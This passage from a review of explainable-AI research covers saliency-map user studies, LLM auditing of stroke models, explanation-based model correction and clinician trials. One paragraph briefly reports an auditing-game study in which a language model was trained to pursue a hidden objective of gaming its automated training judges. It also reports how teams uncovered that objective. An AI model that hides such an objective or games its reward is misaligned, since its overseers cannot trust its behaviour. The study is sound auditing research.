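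In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells classifiers for dog breeds. They saw photographs with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The maps were made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3 respectively. For the model that relied on backgrounds they were 2, 2 and 3, and for the model trained on wrong labels they were 1, 2 and 1.

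Participants also rejected a model with random weights in its top layer and a model tested on breeds that were not in its training data. They mostly gave a model's wrong labels as their reason for rejecting it, and rarely mentioned the maps. However, most participants said that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, and some still recommended that model.

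Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people fail to identify defective models through attributions. Their results also allow a milder reading, that people use attribution maps when a model's predictions don't reveal the flaw. Wrong training labels, random weights and dog breeds unfamiliar to the model all led to errors that anyone who knows the breeds can see without a map. A model that relies on backgrounds can label every picture correctly, so the maps may be the only clue to the flaw, and participants did use them in this case.

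The published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) contain a similar objection. One reviewer pointed out that participants could choose only one reason for their rating, so someone who had used both the labels and the maps would probably have named the labels, the more obvious clue. The reviewer suggested showing only pictures that the model had labelled correctly. Another reviewer thought the researchers had not always used the methods correctly. To find out why a model misclassifies a picture, for example, a developer should explain the model's error rather than its output.

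Adebayo and colleagues note that people may depend less on labels in a subject they know little about. Every participant saw maps, so the study can't show how well people would have done with the labels alone.

### Known and unknown cues

A developer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know whether it has a flaw, or which flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment around this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, who doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag.

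The experiments used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of children's hands, which show how far the bones have developed. In each dataset, the researchers picked one class and added a spurious cue to its training pictures, which was a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one version, every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class carried the tag "MGH".

To check that a network f had come to rely on the cue, they calculated a spurious score:

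score = P( f(x + cue) = c | f(x) ≠ c )

Here c is the class that had the cue in training. The researchers took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to class c. They called a network flawed if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

They then defined three measures of how well an explanation method exposes the flaw. Each uses S, the similarity between two explanations:

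| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The flawed network's explanation of a picture with the cue, and an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue | The explanation reveals the cue |
| Cause for concern | The flawed and the sound network's explanations of a picture without the cue | Nothing warns the user about the flaw |
| False alarm | The flawed and the sound network's explanations of a picture with the cue | The sound network looks flawed too |

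For saliency maps, S is close to 0 for two unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On the hand X-rays, the known-cue measure was 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag, depending on the method, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background, so the maps could reveal a tag but not a blur. The false-alarm measure for the tag was 0.51 to 0.68, because the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, was the best method at highlighting the tag and also the most prone to false alarms.

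The cause-for-concern measure is harder to interpret. It was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, and Adebayo and colleagues regard values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. So the flawed network's maps differed from the sound network's, even on X-rays without a tag. The researchers still concluded that the maps gave no warning. This is probably right in practice, because an engineer has only one network and can't compare its maps with those of a sound one.

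The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but did poorly on the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores did not differ reliably between flawed and sound networks. Software that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

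The last method ranked training pictures by their influence on an output. For a tagged X-ray, the flawed network's most influential training pictures tended to have the tag too. But to find the flaw this way, the engineer would have to pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the results had in common. A standard quality check for such rankings could also mislead the engineer. It measures the share of the most influential pictures that belong to the same class as the picture being explained, and this share rose when the network was flawed.

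### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, again from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They told one group that the model might rely on spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three types of explanation. The median ratings were:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
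|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned did not reject the flawed model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown concept scores rejected it, and only when the cue was visible. People who were warned but given no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

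Among people who had not been warned, all three types of explanation lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, a difference that the researchers report as statistically significant. With saliency maps or concept scores, the sound model's median stayed at 4, so these participants doubted the flawed model more than the sound one. Influential training pictures made people equally doubtful about both. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company would be unlikely to withdraw a model because its testers were undecided.

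The researchers describe the participants as practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Another 50 said they were very familiar with the subject, and 99 had little or no familiarity with it. Experienced developers may do better than these medians.

### Confirming a suspicion

A common reply is that explanations can still confirm a suspicion, even if they rarely create one. Adebayo and colleagues accept this for visible cues. They advise a developer who suspects a tag to compute saliency maps on pictures that have the tag, for the class the tag goes with. With TCAV, the developer has to test the tag itself as a concept.

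However, a developer who suspects a specific flaw can test the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, for instance by calculating the spurious score for the suspected tag. This score is better evidence than a saliency map, because the maps often highlighted the tag even for networks without the flaw. Explanations are more useful when the suspected feature is hard to insert or remove.

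The reply also understates the value of explanations, because people sometimes find a cue they did not suspect, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag in the horse pictures. That tag was common enough that anyone who looked through many heat maps would come across it. The cause-for-concern measure covers only pictures without the cue. If the people checking a model also see pictures with the cue, they may find it, provided it occupies a definite place in the picture and they recognise it as irrelevant.

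Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, took recordings of emotional speech and added a cough to every "happy" one. A network trained on these recordings recognised happiness with an AUC of 0.943, up from 0.761 without the coughs, because it could use the cough as a cue. The researchers then silenced short stretches of a recording in many combinations to score how much each stretch affected the network's output. These scores distinguished the coughs from the rest of the recording with an AUC of 0.92.

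Bolaños and colleagues conclude that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. That is plausible, since a cough is easy to hear and has nothing to do with happiness, but they did not test it on listeners. In their example recording, the explanation for a network trained on the original speech highlighted the word "great" but also gave the cough some importance. A listener might therefore have suspected this network too, although it did not have the planted flaw.

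### Judging the model or judging the picture

Whether saliency maps help also depends on the task. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and divided their tasks into questions about the AI, such as what it would predict or whether it relied on an irrelevant feature, and questions about the image, such as which species of bird it showed.

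Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image, and the evidence of a benefit was most consistent when people looked for bugs and biases. In tasks about the AI, the maps were mostly useful when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, which include trials where clinicians see a biased model and have their diagnoses scored, the maps helped only when the AI was right. Müller considers this pattern plausible because people judging the AI need to notice that it is using the wrong part of the image, while people judging an image need to learn where to look.

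The maps show only which parts of an image a network relies on, which also explains why they helped with some flaws and not others. People could use them to detect a network that relied on the background, but the maps did not help people predict the answers of a network that confused two similar species of fox.

Müller treats the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence that saliency maps are useful, because people who saw the maps were less willing to recommend a biased model than a sound one. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that people did not reject the biased model outright. The two interpretations apply different standards to similar results. A rating of 3 is of little use to someone who must decide immediately whether to buy a model, but a development team can act on a slight doubt by running further tests before it decides.

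The review gives only a rough measure of how often saliency maps help. Of the 47 studies that compared them with no explanation, 55 per cent reported a benefit, 70 per cent reported no effect and 30 per cent reported harm. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one study can report several results. Müller warns against reading much into them. The review included studies regardless of their quality, and only about half reported any statistical analysis. At least 62 per cent used lay people as participants, and only 6 per cent used AI experts.

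Some evidence also points to limits in the search for flaws. In one study, maps helped people show that a model relied on an irrelevant feature, but were less helpful for showing that it did not. In another, AI developers who found an apparent problem in a few examples stopped looking for more.

### Searching step by step

People might overlook fewer flaws if they followed a procedure. The US Army has long used after-action reviews, in which soldiers go over what should have happened in an exercise, what did happen and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted this method for checking an AI system and tested it with 65 people. All had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a course in AI or machine learning, so they were domain experts rather than developers.

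The participants watched an AI agent lose a game based on *StarCraft II*, in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The agent chooses its moves by predicting how the game would continue after each option and how likely it would be to win. At two points in the game, the participants looked for problems in a diagram of part of this calculation. Everyone saw the same diagram, but one group searched however they liked, while the other worked through it row by row, writing down what was wrong, why it might have happened and what they would change. The second group could also label each problem.

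The diagram contained ten bugs that the researchers had found in the agent. They exaggerated those that were too subtle to notice. In one, the agent predicted that it would face two new troops of a certain type, although the enemy had only one building that could make them and each building makes one per round. In another, it mixed up the two sides' chances of winning.

| Average per participant | With the review procedure | Without it |
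|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Precision (share of reports that were real bugs) | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

The procedure improved recall without lowering precision, which is unusual because people who report more problems normally raise more false alarms too. Participants who used it also spent more time on the task, which may account for some of the difference. Participants whose labels referred to the game, to the AI's reasoning or to sums that did not add up tended to find more bugs, but better players might have written better labels.

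Both groups still missed most of the bugs, even though they knew that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems. Khanna and colleagues attribute this partly to the two-hour sessions. Everyone saw the explanation, so the experiment does not show how much the diagram helped. But it suggests that people with no training in AI can find faults in a model's reasoning if the explanation uses terms they understand. Participants could recognise an impossible number of troops because they knew how such games work, much as a physician might recognise an impossible blood pressure.

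### AI systems as auditors

A language model can work through far more cases than a person can in a two-hour session. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether a language model could find flaws planted in medical models. Eight models were trained on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. They included logistic regressions, Explainable Boosting Machines, boosted decision trees and neural networks.

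From each of these sound models they made three flawed copies by adding a function δ to its output:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

The output f(x) is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 raises a risk of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 27 per cent. The first copy underestimated the risk for one group of patients, with δ = −1 for everyone in the group. The second reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age, so that the factor lowered the predicted risk. In the third, the output jumped by 1, up or down, at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

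The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could not see inside the models, but it could write code to query them with invented patients. The researchers told it to describe what the model computed and list any problems, and specified three kinds of problem to report. They did not tell it that anyone had planted a flaw. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, usually in about 16 minutes, and a program checked its reports against rules the researchers had fixed beforehand.

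The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses concerned the same model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial perception, the smallest of the reversals. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage, because the researchers knew which flaws to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas the language model had to rely on its own medical knowledge.

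The language model also reported many problems that the researchers had not planted. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, such as a jump of 0.15 where the rules required at least 0.25. These jumps were common in the tree-based models and the Explainable Boosting Machines, whose predictions move in steps. But 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model being examined.

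In the flawed models, the planted flaw almost always came first in the list of problems. But a user can't rely on this order to spot a flaw, because GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of sound models. The first problem on the list passed the check in only 6 of these audits, and in 11 the program could not find it in the model. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model is flawed would therefore have to check the first item on the list like any other.

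Such checks are easy to run because every report contains a claim about how the model's output changes with its inputs, which a program can test by querying the model. Liu and Yang recommend having the language model propose problems and a program check them before a person reads the list.

A program can't tell from the model alone whether a surprising pattern is an error or a medical discovery. The language model listed 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, but only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of features. Most of the surprises were therefore probably noise that the models had learned rather than medical discoveries.

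The test does not show how well such an auditor would do with an unexpected kind of flaw. The planted flaws were large, and the instructions described the three categories they belonged to. The blinded study was harder in this respect, because half of its participants did not know that there might be a cue.

Auditing games come closer to an open-ended search. Their organisers train a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then give teams different levels of access to the model and challenge them to discover the objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the automated judges used in training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three discovered the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's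 internal features. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. GPT-6 Astra found a jump in a stroke model using only queries, but it had just 25 inputs to vary and a specified kind of problem to report.

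## Correcting a model through its explanations

An auditor who finds a flaw still has to get rid of it. TEIRESIAS let an expert do this by typing in a missing rule, but a neural network has no rules to add or delete. Explanatory interactive learning is an attempt to give people a similar kind of control. A person marks what is wrong with an explanation, and software turns the marks into a change in the model. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the procedure as a loop:

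1. The software picks a case, such as a photograph, and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation, such as a heat map.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part.
3. The software uses these corrections to train the model again.
4. The loop repeats until the user runs out of time or the model is good enough.

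This method is new in that a person marks bad reasons behind right answers. A model that relies on a hospital's tag may be right about nearly every X-ray, so a person who corrected only its wrong answers would have little to correct. For the same reason, accuracy on similar X-rays can't show whether the model is good enough. The developer needs test data in which the tag is missing or no longer correlates with the correct answer.

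### Deleting words

The simplest repair is to delete the misleading feature and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, tried this with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94.0 per cent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". This word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group. To test the classifier outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject, and it classified only 57.3 per cent of them correctly.

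Crowd workers who were not machine-learning experts then cleaned up the classifier. Each worker saw ten posts, each with an explanation of up to ten words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The first ten workers produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers cleaned up each of these, which gave 50, and a third round gave 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words.

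The usual accuracy test would not have shown this kind of improvement. When the researchers cleaned the data by hand, accuracy rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages but fell to 88.6 per cent on the newsgroup posts.

The workers did better when the software chose posts that together covered many of the influential words than when it chose posts at random. No group deleted words without seeing explanations, so a plain list of common words might have produced some of the gain. The method also needs features that people can judge one at a time. For example, deleting single pixels would not help with a tag that appears in a different place in each picture.

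### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, keep all the features but discourage the model from using the marked ones. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Their loss has three terms:

L = − Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is for right answers. For picture n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. A picture costs 0.11 if the correct class gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gets 0.1.
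- The second term is for right reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked pixel j of picture n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the network's output changes as that pixel changes. Sensitivity to a marked pixel therefore adds to the loss, while unmarked pixels add nothing.
- The third term is a routine one that keeps the weights θᵢ small.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. Developers normally choose such numbers by checking accuracy on spare data, but if that data contains the same cue, a network that uses the cue would score higher. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is far too high, the right answers have almost no effect on training, and the network does no better than guessing.

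The researchers tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6 per cent of the training pictures correctly, but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

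Schramowski and colleagues applied a version of this penalty to a flaw that nobody had planted. Their networks detected fungal infection in images of sugar beet leaves lying on a nutrient gel. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a normal photograph, and its accuracy of 99 per cent seemed too high for such a difficult task. Heat maps showed that it recognised infected leaves by the gel, which reflected light differently around them. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers penalised its use in every image.

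They had no images without the gel, so they tested the network by replacing the background with an average value. They also ran a test on pictures of clothes with the same kind of grey squares as the digits, using a program that marked the squares perfectly in place of a person. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Who marked the cue | With the cue, before | With the cue, after | Cue neutralised, before | Cue neutralised, after |
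|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Simulated user | 97 (training pictures) | 89 (training pictures) | 48 | 85 |
| Leaves, background set to its own average | Plant biologist | 99 | 95 | 81 | 87 |
| Leaves, background set to the average of the whole image | Plant biologist | 99 | 95 | 50 | 82 |

The leaf figures give healthy and infected leaves equal weight, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. After the correction, the heat maps for infected leaves often highlighted the spots that the disease causes. The correction worked less well for a second network, which used ordinary colour photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89 to 87 per cent, and the researchers could not get it to ignore the background completely, probably because such photographs contain less information about the leaf.

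The software can also turn a person's marks into new training pictures. It copies a picture, scrambles the marked part and keeps the label, so the marked part no longer predicts the answer. On the clothing pictures, three copies per picture gave the same 85 per cent as the penalty. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a version in which a person accepts or discards altered pictures that the software proposes. It also includes a useful control for such methods, a "random teacher" that accepts or discards pictures at random. Comparing the person with the random teacher shows whether any improvement comes from the person's judgement or only from the extra pictures.

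### When the map improves but the model may not

A cleaner heat map is weak evidence of a repair, because the penalty may act on the same quantity that the map displays. Schramowski and colleagues also tried to correct a network that relied on the source tag in the horse pictures described earlier. They penalised its gradients on the tag, and afterwards the gradient map no longer highlighted the tag. Accuracy on five kinds of picture fell from 78 to 73 per cent. But horse pictures in the test set still had tags, so neither result shows whether the network had stopped using them. Cutting the tag out or pasting it onto other pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would be a better test.

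A network can keep the penalty low while still using the cue, because gradients can miss an input's influence, as explained earlier. If the tag is far brighter than the threshold for answering "horse", the gradient and the penalty are both zero even though the tag decides the answer.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, doubt that the penalty of Ross and colleagues is much use in practice. They argue that saliency maps are an unreliable guide to what a network uses, and that the terms for right answers and right reasons can push the weights in opposite directions. Their own method alternates between training on the labels and training an extra layer to respond to the whole picture as it would to the relevant part alone. In their experiments, the penalty rarely did better than ordinary training. One task was to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings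 of cats with round heads. They then removed the bodies to check whether the networks had learned to use the heads. With 100 training pictures, ordinary training reached 62.3 per cent on this test, the penalty 60.6 per cent, and their own method 81.3 per cent.

These training sets were small and had no planted cue, so the comparison is weak evidence about cases like the sugar beet study, where the penalty had to counter a strong cue. Tao and Shokri's other objection, that a developer who knows about a cue can remove it from the data, is harder to answer. In the sugar beet study, the researchers could have used the masks that marked the background to cut it out before training. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people's marks may be imprecise, and removing everything marked could destroy useful information.

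### Editing curves

In an additive model, a person can change the faulty part directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that displays the model's curves and lets users flatten, smooth or delete parts of them with a mouse. The program also shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy and which patients the edit affects.

A machine-learning researcher and a physician discussed the pneumonia model from the asthma case, and the researcher used it to edit the model. They deleted the effect of asthma, so the model treats asthma patients as having average risk. They also smoothed out an unexplained jump in risk at about age 86, and raised the risk for patients over 100, which the model had put at the level of people 30 years younger. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. It wrongly moved two of them into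 the high-risk group, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

Nobody had data on what would have happened to the asthma patients without intensive care, so the team could not measure how accurate the model would be without the misleading pattern. The case for the edits depends on the physician's medical knowledge and a preference for caution. Patients over 100 might really be more likely to survive pneumonia, but the physicians would not risk denying them care without strong evidence.

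An edit can also remove a pattern that is true and useful. Another physician used the program on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The curve for breathing rate wobbled where it should have risen steadily. Replacing it with a straight line would have fixed this, but also removed a flat stretch covering children with moderately fast breathing, many of whom have asthma or bronchiolitis and probably don't need sepsis treatment. The physician chose a gentler edit that only stopped the curve from falling.

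Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model disagreed about a similar pattern. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with slightly more. Five thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of these five removed the pattern anyway, and one of them explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

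Whether such an edit improves the model depends on what the model is for. For a health insurer, for instance, deleting the asthma pattern would only make the predictions less accurate. GAM Changer records every edit and the reason for it, and users can restore earlier versions.

### Removing concepts

Deleting a concept from a concept bottleneck model changes the model itself, whereas correcting the concept's value changes only one prediction. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested whether deletion is enough to correct a model, using photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Six people looked through the concepts of two models, which were patches of training pictures in one and words in the other, and removed those that seemed spurious, such as "beach" or "forest".

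The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, then the accuracy for the group on which the model did worst. The second figure matters more here because a model that relies on backgrounds does badly on birds in unusual surroundings.

| | Patch model, average | Patch model, worst group | Word model, average | Word model, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 25.8 |
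| Concepts removed | 92.6 | 74.4 | 61.2 | 13.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 92.4 | 72.5 | 66.9 | 33.2 |
| Removed, then retraining with CBDebug | 93.7 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 51.9 |

Removing concepts helped the patch model a little but made the word model much worse, perhaps because the word model had only 10 to 30 concepts and depended heavily on the ones people removed. Ordinary retraining led the models to rely on substitutes. For example, after people removed "forest" and "tree", the word model started using "bamboo" to recognise landbirds.

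CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, tries to prevent this by changing how much each training picture counts. It measures how strongly the rejected concepts appear in each picture, then makes a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between background and bird. A classifier estimates the probability η that a given combination of background and label comes from the shuffled copy. The picture's weight is

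u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on water is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. For a waterbird on land, η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. CBDebug also blends rejected backgrounds into some low-weight pictures without changing their labels.

The gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points in the word model's worst-group accuracy across the six people's sessions. The researchers had also told participants to look for spurious concepts, so the experiment tested repairing flaws more than discovering them. When a language model chose the concepts instead of people, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity portraits from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent.

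### Tracing the fault to the data

If the flaw comes from a mistake in preparing the data, correcting the model leaves the mistake in place for the next model. Suppose a bank's script replaces missing incomes with zero. An explanation might show that income has a strange effect, but not where the zeros came from. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) connects explanations to data provenance, a record of every step that produced each value.

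PROXAI uses SHAP to find the most important features and influence scores to find the training cases that most affected a puzzling prediction. It then traces those features and cases through the record to the steps that created or changed them. In the bank's case, a developer could find the script, correct it and retrain the model. PROXAI is a demonstration, so it shows how to search for such a fault but not how often the search succeeds.

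Sometimes the training data contain too few examples of some group. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for groups that are rare in the data and on which the model makes unusually many errors, such as people with red hair in a model that detects lipstick. An image generator then alters existing training pictures to show the rare feature, and a second model discards pictures in which the change failed or the label no longer fits. Xu and colleagues report that retraining on the remaining pictures reduces errors without creating new ones. They warn that earlier repairs of this kind could introduce new flaws or make the model worse on pictures it had classified correctly.

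### The quality of people's corrections

All these methods except the automatic ones depend on what people mark. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order in which people see good and bad explanations affects their corrections. An earlier study had found that people who first saw a system do well later relied on it too much, though participants in that study could not correct the system.

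Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box that supposedly showed what a face detector had relied on. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 pictures, of which 60 per cent had a correct box. The share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed the same for a third.

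Order made little difference to the quality of the corrections. In all three groups, participants' final boxes covered an average of about 75 per cent of the face. The difficulty of the picture mattered much more. The boxes covered 88 per cent of the face in easy pictures and 62 per cent in hard ones. Order had a small effect on agreement with the detector. When the detector's box was wrong and the picture was hard, participants' boxes overlapped with it by 19 per cent in the group that had seen many errors early on, and by 24 per cent in the other two groups.

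In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and were told in between that their feedback was being used to update the model. The first session differed between groups, and the second was the same for everyone. Agreement in the second session was between 61 and 63 per cent in all groups, and trust ratings did not differ either. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to explanatory interactive learning. However, the participants only needed to know what a face looks like, which almost anyone does. They did not have to decide whether a feature was a valid reason for a prediction, as the plant biologist did.

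People's impressions are also a poor guide to whether a correction has worked. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who corrected boxes around objects thought the system was less accurate than did people who only said whether it was right. All groups thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed. When people adjusted a list of words that identified a text's topic, they thought the system improved, although it had not changed.

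An expert who is confidently wrong can do more harm than a careless one, because the software applies wrong corrections as readily as right ones. Ross and colleagues trained a network on small coloured pictures that it could classify by either of two valid rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. When they penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the top row. When they penalised it for using either, it did no better than guessing. An expert who marks a real but unfamiliar sign of disease as irrelevant could therefore remove it from the model. The plant biologist had an easier task, since she only had to rule out the background. Some infected leaves had no visible symptoms, and even an expert could not say which part of those leaves the network should have used.

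## Trials with professionals who receive explained predictions

A physician usually can't correct a diagnostic model, but an explanation might show her that a prediction has a bad basis and should be ignored. Trials with professionals test this by measuring how well they decide, for instance what share of diagnoses they get right.

Good predictions can help people even without explanations. The effect of the explanation is

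effect = accuracy with prediction and explanation − accuracy with prediction only

so a trial needs a condition in which people receive predictions without explanations. It also needs some wrong predictions, or it can't show whether explanations help people catch them.

### A model that responded to age

A trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in December 2023 met both requirements. Several University of Michigan researchers led it, and the university describes it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023). The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary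 disease was to be the cause.

Participants first diagnosed two patients without help, and got 73.0 per cent of the diagnoses right. They then saw six patients with a model's predictions. For three of these the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. The table shows how accuracy changed from the starting level, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

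| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions did much more harm than the standard ones did good. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the loss.

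The heatmaps contained a clue to the pneumonia model's bias. To create this bias, the researchers trained a network to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as the probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which become less dense with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs.

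Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinician must first realise that the bright areas show what the prediction depended on, not where the disease is, then decide that bones are a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia and discount a probability already seen. None of this requires working out that the bones stood for age, which the heatmap doesn't reveal. The trial can't show at which step people failed, because it scored only their diagnoses. Clinicians who kept to the model's answer got the same score whether they thought the map looked odd or never looked at it.

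Some clinicians may indeed not have looked closely at the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. It also describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without added numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. These two studies come closest to replicating the JAMA trial, but neither used its biased models. In both, the researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the results are better evidence of how physicians respond to explanations than of how well any method computes them.

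### Ultrasound

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The ten participants judged 65 images on their own, then 65 with a model's estimate, and finally 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of training images that the model had matched to the new image, much as a clinician might compare a fetus to a 30-week fetus she has seen before.

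The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, especially as Nicolson and colleagues used a test that assumes different people took part in each stage. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

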